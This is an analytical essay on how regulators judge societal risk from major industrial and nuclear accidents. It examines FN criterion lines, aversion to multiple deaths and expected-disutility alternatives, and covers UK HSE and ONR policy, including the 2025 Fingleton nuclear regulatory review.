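*Risk is more than just a number*, a 1996 report by the Health Council of the Netherlands, warned that risk analyses often neglect indirect effects such as economic damage and lost jobs, though these can be the most important part of the risk. This is a strong argument for including indirect effects, but not necessarily for doing so by giving the deaths a heavier weight.

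Imagine a release that kills 100 people and contaminates £1 billion worth of land. At £2 million a death, the total loss is £1.2 billion, the equivalent of 600 deaths. An exponent of about 1.39 would produce the same total from the deaths alone. The trouble comes when the analyst uses that exponent for other accidents:

| Accident | Deaths | Other losses | Total when added directly | Total with a at 1.39 |
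|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release onto farmland | 100 | £1 billion | £1.2 billion | £1.2 billion |
| Plane crash at sea | 100 | £50 million | £250 million | £1.2 billion |
| Same release after everyone has left | 0 | £1 billion | £1 billion | Nothing |

The weight makes the plane crash look nearly five times as bad as it is and misses the evacuated farmland completely.

Giving large accidents extra weight would be more defensible within a single industry if other losses there rose fairly regularly with the number of deaths. The analyst would also not have to price losses such as social and political disruption, for which HSE had no agreed values in 1992. A later study funded by the regulator reviewed the research on societal concerns, an idea that the summary of HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* calls "somewhat elusive and nebulous". Lost trust in government is especially hard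 to value, and it need not depend on the number of deaths. For example, the four deaths at Lyme Bay led to licensing for outdoor activities.

HSE's 1992 list of costs could lead an analyst to count the same losses twice. It included a price for the lives lost, adjusted for extra aversion to multiple deaths, and separate items for lost land and plant and for social and political disruption. But HSE had just explained that people take large accidents more seriously partly because of those other losses. If the adjustment already reflects them, adding them separately makes the total too high.

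### What a large accident reveals

An unexpected accident gives people a reason to revise their estimate of a hazard, and the more unexpected it was, the more they should revise it. A near miss may be as informative as a disaster. The operators at Three Mile Island misread what was happening and switched off the emergency cooling. Nobody died of radiation sickness, but the accident exposed a weakness that other reactors might share. An accident that kills many people in a familiar way, such as a coach crash, may reveal very little.

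Learning from an accident that similar plants are dangerous is also not a harm in itself, because the plants were already dangerous and their operators now have a chance to fix them. The discovery can still be expensive, for instance if a government shuts every plant of the same design while engineers investigate. An analyst can add the estimated cost of the shutdown to the other losses.

### Preference as a reason for extra weight

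If the analyst has already counted the deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals, the damage to communities and industries, and the cost of any shutdowns, the only remaining reason to give deaths in large accidents more weight is that people prefer deaths not to happen together. The analyst could test for this preference by asking people to compare two hazards with the same expected deaths and the same other losses, one that kills people together and one that kills them separately. Someone who would still spend more to prevent the large accident would be averse to multiple deaths as such.

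Much of the concern about major hazards does not depend on how many people a single accident kills. Mansfield (2003), in *Gauging Societal Concerns*, lists choice, dread, mistrust and moral outrage among the influences on which risks people tolerate. All of these can apply to a hazard that kills people one at a time. They may justify a stricter standard for nuclear power than for road travel, but not a steeper criterion line on the FN diagram for either.

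HSE called the aversion "known" but cited no evidence for it there, and surveys have tested whether people have it. Even if they do, a regulator would need to know how strong it is. Exponents of 1.2 and 2 both express aversion, but the blast wall is worth £1 million with the first and £40 million with the second.

Under the formula N^a, the weight given to each death also rises by the same factor every time the number of deaths increases tenfold. At an exponent of 1.5, each death in an accident that kills ten people counts about three times as much as a death in an accident that kills one, and the weight roughly triples again at 100 deaths and again at 1,000. No single value of a can describe the view of somebody who thinks it much worse for 100 people to die together than separately, but sees no further difference between one accident that kills 10,000 people and ten that kill 1,000 each.

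## The case for counting every death equally, and against criterion lines

A regulator that counts every death equally needs no exponent. It judges how well a safety measure protects life by the average number of deaths the measure prevents, whether they would have happened together or separately. This view conflicts with steep criterion lines, which demand extra precautions against large accidents. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) make the broader objection that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions, and argue that regulators should compare hazards by the average harm they do.

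### What extra weight costs in lives

Money spent on preventing large accidents is not available for preventing small ones. The £1 million blast wall discussed earlier would prevent 0.2 expected deaths over 20 years. Suppose the company could instead spend the money on handrails, machine guards and similar measures, which prevent deaths one at a time. If these cost £2 million per death prevented, they would prevent 0.5 expected deaths. With an exponent of 1.5, the wall is worth £4 million and the smaller measures only £1 million, so the company would build the wall and 0.3 more people would die on average.

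The people at risk would have reason to object. If both options protect the same 1,000 people, the wall lowers each person's chance of death over the 20 years by 1 in 5,000, and the smaller measures lower it by 1 in 2,000. Anyone who cared only about surviving would choose the smaller measures. People might still choose the wall if they also cared about what a disaster would do to the survivors, but an analyst can count that harm separately. The choice is harder if the wall protects neighbours and the handrails protect workers, because it then also depends on who ought to bear the risk.

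The extra weight grows quickly with the number of deaths and the steepness of the line. In the presentation *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineering consultant Høj treats the slope as an exponent and values preventing a single death at 7 million Swiss francs. At slope -2, each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts as 700 million francs. The whole accident counts as 70 billion, about 69 billion more than 100 separate deaths would. For 1,000 deaths, the excess is nearly 7 trillion francs. At slope -3 it is about 7,000 trillion, while the world's annual economic output is less than 100 trillion. Høj recommends modelling the indirect losses of a large accident directly instead of using a slope to represent them.

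The Dutch line only limits accident frequencies and does not put a price on anything, as a defender could point out. But an operator that has to meet the line must pay whatever that costs, and the money could have prevented deaths elsewhere.

### A verdict from one point on the curve

A plant fails if its curve is above the criterion line anywhere, so whether it passes depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line.

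Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out this objection again with a measure of how far a curve exceeds its line. At each number of deaths they divide the plant's frequency by the frequency the line allows, and they take the largest result, which they call v. For a line of slope -1,

v = the largest value of N × F(N) / C

If v is 1, the curve just touches the line. If v is 2, the plant has to halve its accident frequency at the worst point on the curve to pass.

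A regulator could use v to see how badly a plant fails the test, but v is a poor guide to how many deaths an improvement would prevent. With C at 0.01, the frequency for the invented plant with a fire, an explosion and a gas cloud is 1.11 times the limit at one death, 1.10 times at ten deaths and exactly the limit at 100 deaths, so v is 1.11. If the operator made the gas cloud impossible, expected deaths would fall by a third, from 0.03 to 0.02 pa, but v would fall only to 1.10 and the plant would still fail.

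Choosing the plant with the smallest v is an example of a minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst feature is least bad. Evans and Verlander would rather minimise expected disutility. Disutility is a number for how bad an outcome is. An analyst gives each size of accident a disutility, multiplies it by the frequency of accidents of exactly that size, and adds up the results:

expected disutility = f(1) × u(1) + f(2) × u(2) + f(3) × u(3) + ...

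Here f(N) is the frequency of accidents that kill exactly N people and u(N) is the disutility of each one. If u(N) is N, the total is expected deaths. If u(N) is N^a with a above 1, large accidents get extra weight. People who are averse to large accidents can therefore reject criterion lines without counting every death equally, because they can include their aversion in u(N) and still add up the harm from the whole curve.

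### Two systems tested against the same line

Suppose the criterion line is F = 0.01/N. System A has accidents of every size from one death to 1,000, and its curve runs exactly along the line. System B has only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and happens 1.1 x 10^-4 times a year.

System A passes, because its curve never rises above the line. Its expected deaths are

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000) = 0.01 × 7.49 = 0.075 pa

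Høj gives the same total for a curve that touches a line of this kind at every whole number of deaths. System B fails because the line allows 100 deaths at a frequency of only 1.0 x 10^-4 pa. Yet System B's expected deaths are 0.011 pa, about a seventh of System A's.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of 100 or more deaths (pa) | 1.0 x 10^-4 | 1.1 x 10^-4 |
| v | 1.0 | 1.1 |
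| Verdict | Passes | Fails |
| Expected deaths (pa) | 0.075 | 0.011 |
| Expected deaths in accidents that kill 100 or more (pa) | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Expected disutility if u(N) is N² | 20 | 1.1 |

System A has more risk because it uses the full allowance at every size of accident, while B uses it at only one. The difference is hard to see on the usual graph, which has logarithmic axes. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* explains that expected deaths equal the area under an FN curve only on ordinary axes. On logarithmic axes, a reader mostly notices that B's curve rises above the line.

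Aversion to large accidents doesn't justify ranking B as worse than A. Even if only accidents that kill 100 or more people count, A has three times B's expected deaths, and weighting each accident by the square of its deaths makes A look 18 times worse. To rank B as worse, someone would have to believe, for example, that accidents killing fewer than 91 people don't matter and that an accident killing 1,000 is no worse than one killing 100.

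The line also directs effort to where it prevents fewer deaths. To pass, B's operator must cut the accident's frequency by about 9%, which would prevent 0.001 deaths a year. Cutting all of A's frequencies by 2% would prevent 0.0015 deaths a year, but the line does not require it.

System A is extreme, since few real plants would follow a line so exactly over such a wide range. But the plant with the fire, the explosion and the gas cloud produced the same reversal with only three sizes of accident.

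### Combining and dividing sites

Whether a site passes can also depend on where the regulator draws its boundary. Suppose two neighbouring sites each have one possible accident that kills 100 people, with a frequency of 6 x 10^-5 pa. The line F = 0.01/N sets a limit of 1 x 10^-4 pa for 100 deaths, so both sites pass. If one company buys both and the regulator treats them as a single site, the combined frequency is 1.2 x 10^-4 pa and the site fails. The plants, the neighbours and the total expected deaths (0.012 pa) have not changed.

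Any fixed limit per site has this problem, including one on expected deaths. With a limit of 0.01 expected deaths pa, each of the two sites would pass at 0.006, but the combined site would fail at 0.012. Giving the combined site the sum of the two limits works for expected deaths, because its expected deaths are also the sum of those at the two sites. The combined site will therefore always pass if both sites pass and fail if both fail.

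Adding allowances does not work in general for criterion lines. Evans and Høj prove this with two systems and a line of F = 1/N, which is far higher than any regulator's but keeps the arithmetic simple. One system has 0.1 accidents pa that each kill ten people, and the other has 0.01 accidents pa that each kill 100. Each system just touches the line, so v is 1 for both. Together they have a frequency of 0.11 pa for ten or more deaths. Adding their allowances doubles the line to 0.2 pa at that point, so v for the combined system is 0.55, well below the limit.

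If both frequencies rise by 80%, each system alone has a v of 1.8 and is clearly intolerable, but the combined system has a v of 0.99 and passes, even though combining them makes neither safer. This happens because the two curves come closest to the line at different numbers of deaths. Doubling the line gives a consistent answer for the two neighbouring sites above only because their accidents are the same size.

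British regulators do not add allowances together, so the test can only become harder to pass when sites merge and easier when they split. If a chemical company sold half its plant, for example, each half would have its own allowance under HSE's fifty-death figure.

Still, a good reason to set a limit for a whole community, as the 1991 transport committee did, is that its residents bear the risk from everything nearby, whoever owns it.

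An analyst can also create a boundary problem inside a single plant. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, a paper on dam safety, compares FN charts with the f-N charts that the US Bureau of Reclamation uses, and gives two examples of how the choice affects the evaluation. The small f usually means the frequency is not cumulative. If a chart plots each possible failure separately, an analyst can split one failure into two by cause, each with half the frequency, and both points will be lower than the original although the dam is no safer. Cumulative frequencies prevent this because the analyst has to add the two back together.

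### Several small reactors on one site

Target 9 covers a whole nuclear site, so it matters whether a company builds one large reactor or several small ones. For example, a company might choose between one large reactor and ten small ones with a tenth of the fuel each. In this example, every reactor has a 1 in a million chance per year of a severe accident, and the deaths are proportional to the amount of fuel released. The BSL is equivalent to 10 accidents per million years.

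| Site | Deaths in each accident | Accidents with 100 or more deaths (per million years) | Expected deaths (per million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large reactor | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ten small reactors that fail separately | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ten small reactors that always fail together | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ten slightly smaller reactors that fail separately | 90 | 0 | 900 |

The ten small reactors that fail separately are at the BSL, while the single large reactor is at a tenth of it, even though both sites have the same expected deaths. Target 9 therefore discourages the design that would kill fewer people in any one accident.

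Target 9 gives a stranger result when ten small reactors fail together rather than separately. A flood or an earthquake might disable all ten at once, killing 1,000 people. Someone averse to large accidents would consider this worse than ten separate accidents killing 100 each, and someone who counted deaths equally would consider it just as bad. But under Target 9 it looks ten times better, because it counts as one accident instead of ten.

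A small change in the size of the accidents can also remove the site from the count. If each accident would kill 90 people instead of 100, the frequency counted under Target 9 falls from the BSL to zero, although expected deaths fall by only a tenth. ONR's advice not to overlook an accident that would kill 99 people should help inspectors catch a case like this, but they would be relying on judgement rather than the target.

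A full criterion line would do better than a single point here. On a line of slope -1 through the BSL, the three sites with 1,000 expected deaths per million years would all be at the limit, and the fourth would be at 90% of it. The line works because each site has accidents of only one size. It would be less reliable if some accidents disabled one reactor and others disabled several.

The company could also put the ten reactors on ten separate sites. Each site would then be at a tenth of the BSL, but the national frequency would not change. The main difference for the public would be who bears the risk. People beside the original site would face a tenth of their previous risk, while people beside the nine new sites would face a new risk.

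### Spreading risk and avoiding catastrophes

Many people think it is fairer to spread a risk than to put all of it on a few people. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that this preference conflicts with aversion to catastrophes if only the number of deaths matters in judging an outcome.

Suppose two people face independent risks of death under two possible arrangements. In one, the first person has a 20% chance of death and the second has none. In the other, each has a 10% chance.

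| Arrangement | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 10% and 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |

Sharing the risk equally reduces the chance of exactly one death by two percentage points and adds one point each to the chance that nobody dies and the chance that both die. Anyone who thinks this is an improvement, and who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, must prefer a coin toss between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death. Keeney calls this attitude risk prone. In terms of disutility, two deaths must be less than twice as bad as one, so the exponent a must be below 1, whereas aversion to catastrophes requires it to be above 1.

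Counting every death equally does not capture the preference for sharing risk either, because its exponent is 1 and so it treats the two arrangements as equally good. Keeney pointed out that expected deaths and the average risk per person both fail to promote equity.

The economist and philosopher John Broome rejected the inference from fairness to risk proneness. In *Equity in Risk Bearing* (1982), he argues that the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which scores each final outcome and weights the scores by their probabilities, cannot value fairness. Suppose one of two people must die. If "the first dies" and "the second dies" have the same score, tossing a coin between them also has that score. Most people would still think it fairer to toss a coin than to choose a victim. One person dies either way, so their preference cannot depend on how bad a second death would be.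 In Keeney's example too, people may prefer equal risks because they are fair, while still wanting to avoid a double death.

Sarin (1983), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, separates two kinds of equality that the argument can confuse. One is equality before the event, when people face the same chance of death. The other is equality after the event, when they all live or all die. He compares four gambles for two people, each with one expected death:

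| Gamble | Chance of death for each person | Possible numbers of deaths | How often both share the same fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between both dying and both living | 50% and 50% | 0 or 2 | Always |
| Coin toss to decide who dies | 50% and 50% | 1 | Never |
| A separate coin toss for each person | 50% and 50% | 0, 1 or 2 | Half the time |
| One person certain to die | 100% and 0% | 1 | Never |

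Tossing a coin to decide which of two people dies gives both the same chance of death and ensures that only one dies. Equal risk before the event is therefore compatible with aversion to catastrophes. The two conflict when risks are independent, as in Keeney's example, but a regulator can value both and trade them off.

Equality after the event conflicts more directly with aversion to multiple deaths, because the most equal gamble is the one in which both people may die together. Sarin illustrates the trade-off with a score that penalises the square of the number of deaths and rewards equal fates. The toss to decide who dies scores better if the weight on equal fates is less than a quarter of the weight on deaths, and the toss in which both share the same fate scores better if it is more.

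It is hard to see why a safety regulator should want equality after the event, since the victim of an accident gains nothing when a neighbour dies too. Taking such equality into account would also make almost no difference to how most accidents are assessed. Under a formula Sarin gives as an example, whether 100 deaths happen together or separately changes the measured inequality in a country of seventy million people by about one part in 700,000.

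Other researchers tried to build both kinds of equality into a single method. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) combined them with the number of deaths in one utility model. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (Fishburn, 1984) examined six conditions that a fair ranking might satisfy for two people and worked out which are compatible. *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (Fishburn and Straffin, 1989) studied ways to compare whole distributions of deaths directly instead of scoring deaths and equality separately. An early survey, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), suggested that most people leaned towards avoiding catastrophes.

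In Britain, limits on individual risk already prevent some unfair distributions of risk. They would rule out a plan that left one person certain to die, even though it has the same expected deaths as the other gambles. A regulator can therefore count deaths equally when it adds up the harm and still protect people from bearing too large a share of the risk. The limits do not settle how to divide risk that falls below them, so it is still arguable whether exposing ten people to a risk of 1 in 100,000 pa is better than exposing one person to a risk of 1 in 10,000 pa.

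### What criterion lines are good for

A criterion line is easier to defend as a screening tool for picking out plants that need a closer look. If its slope is -1, the errors it can produce are limited. Accidents that kill N or more people cause at least N × F(N) expected deaths pa, so any plant that fails the line F = 0.01/N must have more than 0.01 expected deaths pa. If no accident can kill more than 1,000 people, a plant that passes can have at most 0.075, the figure for System A. Whether a plant passes depends on the shape of its curve only if its expected deaths fall between those two figures.

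This gap is wide, but analysts' estimates of release sizes and accident frequencies can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a screen need not be much more precise than the estimates it tests. The gap also grows slowly, since raising the largest possible accident from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 raises the upper figure only from 0.075 to 0.098.

A line of slope -2 does not sort plants by expected deaths in this way. For example, a plant whose only accident kills 1,000 people at 1.1 x 10^-9 pa fails under the Dutch line, while one whose only accident kills a single person at 9 x 10^-4 pa passes. The second plant has about 800 times as many expected deaths. Someone who thought harm rose with the square of the number of deaths would accept that result, but anyone who counted deaths equally would want a different screen.

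Supporters also value the graph because it clearly shows how frequency relates to the size of an accident. For this reason the safety consultancy TÜV Rheinland, on its page *Societal risk criteria*, considers FN criteria helpful in context, though it concedes they have drawbacks. Two plants with the same expected deaths may need very different emergency plans if one could kill two people and the other 2,000. This is a good reason to draw the curve, and Evans and Verlander's objection doesn't apply to it, but it is a weaker reason to judge the plant by a line. TÜV Rheinland also points out that a line can influence design, because a steep slope favours designs that cannot kill as many people, such as a plant that stores less toxic gas.

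A further advantage of a line is that it needs no agreed utility function. To calculate expected disutility, a regulator has to state how much worse 1,000 deaths are than ten, and HSE found no agreed values for the wider harm from accidents. A regulator setting a line can use precedents such as Canvey to judge which frequencies are too high, but still has to choose a slope, which involves much the same judgement about large accidents in a less visible form. Comparing plants may not require an agreed function either. System A is worse than System B whether the exponent is 1 or 2, so people who disagree about aversion can still agree about which system to improve first.

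Minimising expected disutility ranks options but doesn't determine when a plant is too dangerous to run at all. A regulator that wants to refuse some plants whatever their benefits still needs a limit. It could set one on expected disutility, which would take account of every accident and could be added across sites. The regulator would need a precedent or a public decision to justify that limit, just as it does for a criterion line.

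The ALARP duty still applies to a plant like System A that meets a criterion line. But the duty helps only if the operator keeps looking for improvements, and Nicholls and Smith found that companies intent on numerical targets stop looking.

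## What force the figures should have: limit, target or guide

A badly drawn criterion line does more harm if regulators can close a plant for exceeding it than if they only inspect the plant more closely. Some people want the figure for intolerable risk to be a binding limit, so that a plant above it must improve or shut. HSE and ONR mostly use their figures to direct inspectors' attention, and base the decision on the ALARP test. Critics of nuclear regulation say operators treat even these guides as targets, and spend more on safety than the risk justifies.

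### The case for a binding limit

The ALARP test alone cannot rule out an unacceptable risk, because a dangerous plant can pass it if making the plant safer would cost too much. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people, five times HSE's figure. Over 20 years, the expected toll is one death. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and the operator must spend up to ten times that value, it must spend up to £20 million to remove the danger. If the only effective measure costs £30 million, the operator has met its ALARP duty and can leave the plant as it is. Under a binding limit, the operator would have to spend the £30 million or close the plant.

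Neighbours would also find it easier to hold a company to a limit than to an inspector's judgement about cost. The law already limits radiation doses in this way, to 20 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public.

But a company can measure or closely estimate the doses it gives people in normal operation, whereas nobody can measure a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year at a single site. Two competent analysts may disagree about that frequency by a factor of ten, so under a binding limit, whether a plant had to close could depend on whose model the regulator believed. The operator would also have a strong motive to lower its estimate.

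The Dutch rule, under which authorities must justify approving a plant above the line, is easier to defend when the estimates are rough.

### What HSE enforced at chemical sites

In its withdrawn guidance on ALARP decisions, HSE told inspectors that operators of chemical sites had to reduce an intolerable risk to an individual "almost irrespective of cost", but its policy was not to enforce a reduction where the intolerable risk was "purely societally based". HSE expected operators to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and to make larger improvements when old plant reached the end of its life.

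The policy matters most where many people each bear a small risk. Suppose a chlorine store has 20,000 neighbours and a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill 60 of them. The average neighbour's risk of death is about 1 in 1.3 million a year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable, yet the store exceeds the fifty-death point. Over 20 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.3. At £2 million a death, a measure that removed the danger would therefore be worth £0.6 million, before any allowance for gross disproportion.

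The policy is hard to reconcile with the ALARP duty in a case like this. A measure that prevents 0.3 deaths is worth the same whether the benefit is shared by ten people or 20,000. HSE stated the policy without giving a reason for it.

The figures still had some influence. Inspectors used a rough estimate of a site's societal risk to decide how detailed a risk assessment to expect, how thorough the operator's ALARP argument should be, and how far costs could exceed benefits before they became grossly disproportionate. For these purposes HSE preferred expected deaths to a criterion line. It converted the fifty-death point into a boundary of 75,000, without stating the units. The number fits expected deaths per million years, since a site whose curve followed the line up to 1,000 deaths would have 0.075 expected deaths a year. By using a total, HSE avoided the odd results of judging a whole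 curve by one point.

O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use*, a paper from inside HSE, reports that about 50 of some 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the figure. If the frequency at each were only 1 in 5,000 pa, Britain could expect an accident of that size at one of the 50 about once a century.

The count of 50 businesses may be too high. O'Donnell describes the criterion as an accident that could "harm" 50 people, while HSE's figure is for deaths. In its societal risk calculations, HSE also had to assume that each site held as much dangerous material as its planning consent allowed, and many companies hold less. But even if only half of the 50 businesses were above the figure, a binding limit would have required about 25 to cut their risk or close. Under HSE's guidance, no business had to do so just because it was above the figure.

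### The 2007 consultation

In 2007 the government consulted on revised policies for societal risk around non-nuclear major-hazard sites on land. One problem was that when HSE gave planning advice, it considered the size and type of each proposed development and the risk to people in it, but not how many people already lived near the site. A council could approve 20 small housing estates, one after another, without HSE ever advising on the total number of people a single accident might kill.

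According to O'Donnell, the consultation confirmed that HSE should look at using societal risk in planning decisions. The investigation into the 2005 Buncefield fuel depot explosion added impetus. HSE then ran trials with three local authorities, covering seven sites, to estimate the societal risk from the existing population and from the population that the authorities' development plans would add.

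HSE was considering a graph with three lines dividing it into four bands, from broadly acceptable to "serious concern or intolerable". It would firmly advise against development near a site well above the top line. HSE also tried mapping the expected deaths a year in each hectare around a site, and treated further building as inadvisable where the figure was above 0.01. In a hectare with 100 residents, 0.01 deaths a year is an average individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's upper limit for the public.

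Stricter advice under the proposals would have left less land for housing, and companies were reluctant to give up consent for material they might one day want to store. HSE thought that planners should consider a site's economic benefits, but that weighing them was outside its own remit, which covered risks to people. A group from several government departments oversaw the work, and HSE needed their agreement to introduce the new approach in 2010/11, as it planned.

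The bands had not become national criteria by 2012, five years after the consultation. HSE's guidance on chemical sites that year described the fifty-death point as the only adopted UK criterion for societal risk, and HSE's policy was still not to enforce it.

### The complaint that guides become targets

The nuclear industry complains that regulators' figures have too much force. In 2025 the government appointed a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to review nuclear regulation. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) calls the UK the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and considers regulation central to the problem. He thinks operators and regulators focus too much on "as low as" and too little on "reasonably practicable".

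He says this starts with regulators, who suffer if something goes wrong but gain nothing when a project succeeds, and so lean towards caution. An operator that disagrees with an inspector often finds it easier to add the safety measure than to defend leaving it out. The measure then counts as good practice, and the next plant has to match it.

Fingleton's main numerical example is ONR's objective for the dose that a site gives a member of the public in normal operation. ONR took HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year and divided it by a 5% risk of death per sievert:

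0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 Sv = 0.02 mSv a year

The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources, and one transatlantic flight gives about 0.08 mSv, four times the yearly objective. ONR's defenders point out that the objective is only the level at which inspectors stop asking for further improvements. Fingleton replies that ONR also says its objectives reflect modern standards, so designers try to meet them.

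One of his cases is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design Hitachi submitted for British approval. During the assessment, the company added expensive air filters to the ventilation system, which reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit, each person's annual dose fell by 0.0001 mSv and their annual risk of death by 1 in 200 million. Even if 100,000 people benefited for 60 years, the filters would prevent only 0.03 deaths, worth £60,000 at £2 million each. If costs can be up to ten times the benefit, ALARP would justify spending up to £600,000. If the filters cost millions, they were clearly disproportionate.

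In another case, inspectors objected to how high the same reactor would lift its spent fuel. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design.

These cases make the complaint credible, but they do not show how widespread the problem is. The review does not reference the evidence behind its case studies, partly because its informants wanted to speak openly. It also takes the government's commitment to nuclear power as given.

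The argument applies less clearly to accidents that kill many people. Fingleton accepts that not all of ONR's targets have the same fault, and that some reflect the large potential harm and the societal concern it causes. He does not single out Target 9, though he wants regulators to review every target. He also repeats the ICRP's warning against calculating deaths from very low doses. The UK EPR's designers checked their reactor against Target 9's lower level, which suggests that they treated it as a goal, but not that it made the reactor more expensive.

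Fingleton recommended that the government define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector by June 2026 and that regulators then revise their figures to match. He also wanted ministers to direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to. This would turn the lower boundary from a guide for inspectors into a presumption in the operator's favour.

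### The government's response and the expert panel

The Chancellor accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle in November 2025, and the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) explained in March how they would be implemented. The government promised an expert panel to hear evidence on how the nuclear sector applies the tolerability framework. The panel would compare ONR's approach with those of nuclear regulators abroad and British regulators of other hazardous industries. It would also consider whether HSE's framework can balance individual and societal risks against the benefits of nuclear technology, and whether ONR should derive numerical targets from that framework.

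The government committed only to asking the panel whether the proposed direction to ONR would be appropriate. It ruled out having the panel revise HSE's framework or its boundaries for other industries, the legal dose limits, or the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose. This excludes HSE's fifty-death point from the review, but not ONR's hundred-death figure.

The panel was due to report by June 2026. On 27 July ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings, and said it would update its risk framework once it received them.

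In a separate reform, the UK government plans to define in legislation when a cost is grossly disproportionate, which the law does not yet define. This could matter as much for large accidents, because a regulator can currently demand a higher ratio of cost to benefit when an accident could kill many people. ONR would lose that option if ministers set one ratio for every case. Letting the ratio rise with the size of the accident would write some aversion to large accidents into law. The government says it will not reduce protection for workers and the public.

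### What the regulatory focus level changes

ONR published its draft principles without waiting for the panel. At present, inspectors may press for improvements when a risk is below the BSO, but they need not. ONR proposes to replace the BSO with a regulatory focus level (RFL) and says that inspectors "should not seek additional safety improvements" when a risk meets it. The operator would still have to make any reasonably practicable improvement, but inspectors would not normally ask for it.

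ONR adds that RFLs are not targets for operators, which may choose their own measures. This answers Fingleton's complaint about the words "target" and "objective", but it may not change how designers behave, because meeting an RFL would still be the surest way to avoid further questions.

The draft also raises several levels, including the one for a member of the public in normal operation, which goes up from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. At a 5% risk per sievert, the new level corresponds to a risk of 5 in a million a year, five times HSE's broadly acceptable boundary. ONR explains the new value by the doses that people near sites might receive and how accurately those doses can be measured. The RFL is therefore a judgement about where inspectors' time is well spent, and no longer follows directly from the risk that HSE thinks people regard as trivial.

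For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the level stays at 1 x 10^-7 pa. What an inspector gives up by stopping there depends on how many people the accident would kill. The table assumes a site exactly at the RFL that runs for 60 years, and values each death prevented at £2 million:

| Deaths in the accident | Expected deaths over 60 years | Value of preventing them | Most the operator must spend at a ratio of ten |
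|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0006 | £1,200 | £12,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | £120,000 | £1.2 million |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | £1.2 million | £12 million |

In the first row, almost any engineering work on a nuclear plant would cost too much to be worth doing, so the inspector is right to move on. In the last row, the law might require a measure costing several million pounds that the inspector should not ask for. ONR could close this gap by having inspectors check expected deaths as well as the frequency before they stop.

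### A population limit that needs no estimate of deaths

The government can also limit societal risk by controlling where companies build reactors. Its planning policy for nuclear power includes a semi-urban population density criterion, which tests whether too many people live near a proposed site. According to Fingleton, inspectors draw a circle of 30 kilometres around the reactor and divide it into 30-degree sectors. In each sector, they count the people living in every one-kilometre ring and give more weight to those closer to the reactor. The method comes from a 1967 paper that modelled a plume of radioactive iodine.

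The sectors matter because the wind carries a plume in one direction. Suppose 50,000 people live at the same distance from a reactor. If they are spread evenly around it, each of the 12 sectors contains about 4,200 of them. If they all live in one town, a plume will probably miss them, but it could reach all 50,000. When every wind direction is equally likely, the average number of people in the plume's path is the same in both cases. A limit on each sector is more restrictive when everyone lives in one town, so it builds in some aversion to large accidents without anyone having to choose an exponent.

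Developers consider the criterion out of date, a complaint that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recorded in its interim report and Fingleton took up in the final one. His best objection is that a site gets the same score for a 10-megawatt reactor as for a 3,000-megawatt station, although the station would contain roughly 300 times as much radioactive iodine. The method also ignores modern designs that make a release less likely. Heysham in Lancashire has two nuclear stations, a grid connection and a skilled workforce, but a new reactor there would probably fail the test because housing has since been built nearby.

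The case for keeping a population limit is that it still protects people if the safety analysis is wrong. An operator can meet Target 9 beside a city if it calculates that a large release is sufficiently rare. If the calculation overlooks a fault, the risk to the city is higher than the operator thinks. A population limit reduces the possible death toll however often the accident happens, and anyone can check it using census data and a map. Heysham also supports keeping a limit, because housing growth means an accident there could now affect more people.

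Fingleton replies that site licensing, dose limits and emergency planning would still protect the public. Licensing and emergency planning do reduce the danger, but neither directly limits how many people live near the reactor. His objection about size is a reason to adjust the criterion rather than abolish it. Inspectors could, for example, multiply each site's score by the amount of radioactive material in the reactor. A small reactor could then go closer to a town, and the test would still not depend on estimates of accident frequency.

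Fingleton considered revising the method for all reactors but thought three years was too long to wait. He proposed letting developers of light-water reactors, the most common type, bypass the test through a 28-day approval process. He was more cautious about less familiar designs. The UK government formally rejected this recommendation because it wants to go further and have an alternative to the current criterion for every class of reactor within a year. It says it will maintain rigorous public safety. But accident estimates are less reliable for less familiar reactors, which makes a population limit more useful for them.

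### Who should decide what is tolerable

Deciding how much risk is tolerable means weighing danger against the benefits of the activity. Fingleton argues that government should do this, and that regulators have had to because ministers gave no clear direction. He notes that HSE also thought it proper for government to consider these questions. He wants ministers to count benefits such as avoided emissions: a single reactor at Hinkley Point C could replace gas that would emit 4.8 million tonnes of carbon a year.

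This argument is strong because an open decision by ministers would be a better basis for the figures than the Canvey precedent or one inquiry inspector's finding.

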